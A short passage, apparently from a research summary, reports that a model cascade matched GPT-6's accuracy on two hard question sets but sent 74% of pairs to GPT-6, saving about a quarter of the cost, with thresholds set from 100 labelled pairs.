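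On two new sets of difficult questions, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues chose the confidence threshold for each set using 100 labelled pairs, and labelling them adds a small amount to the cost of a cascade.
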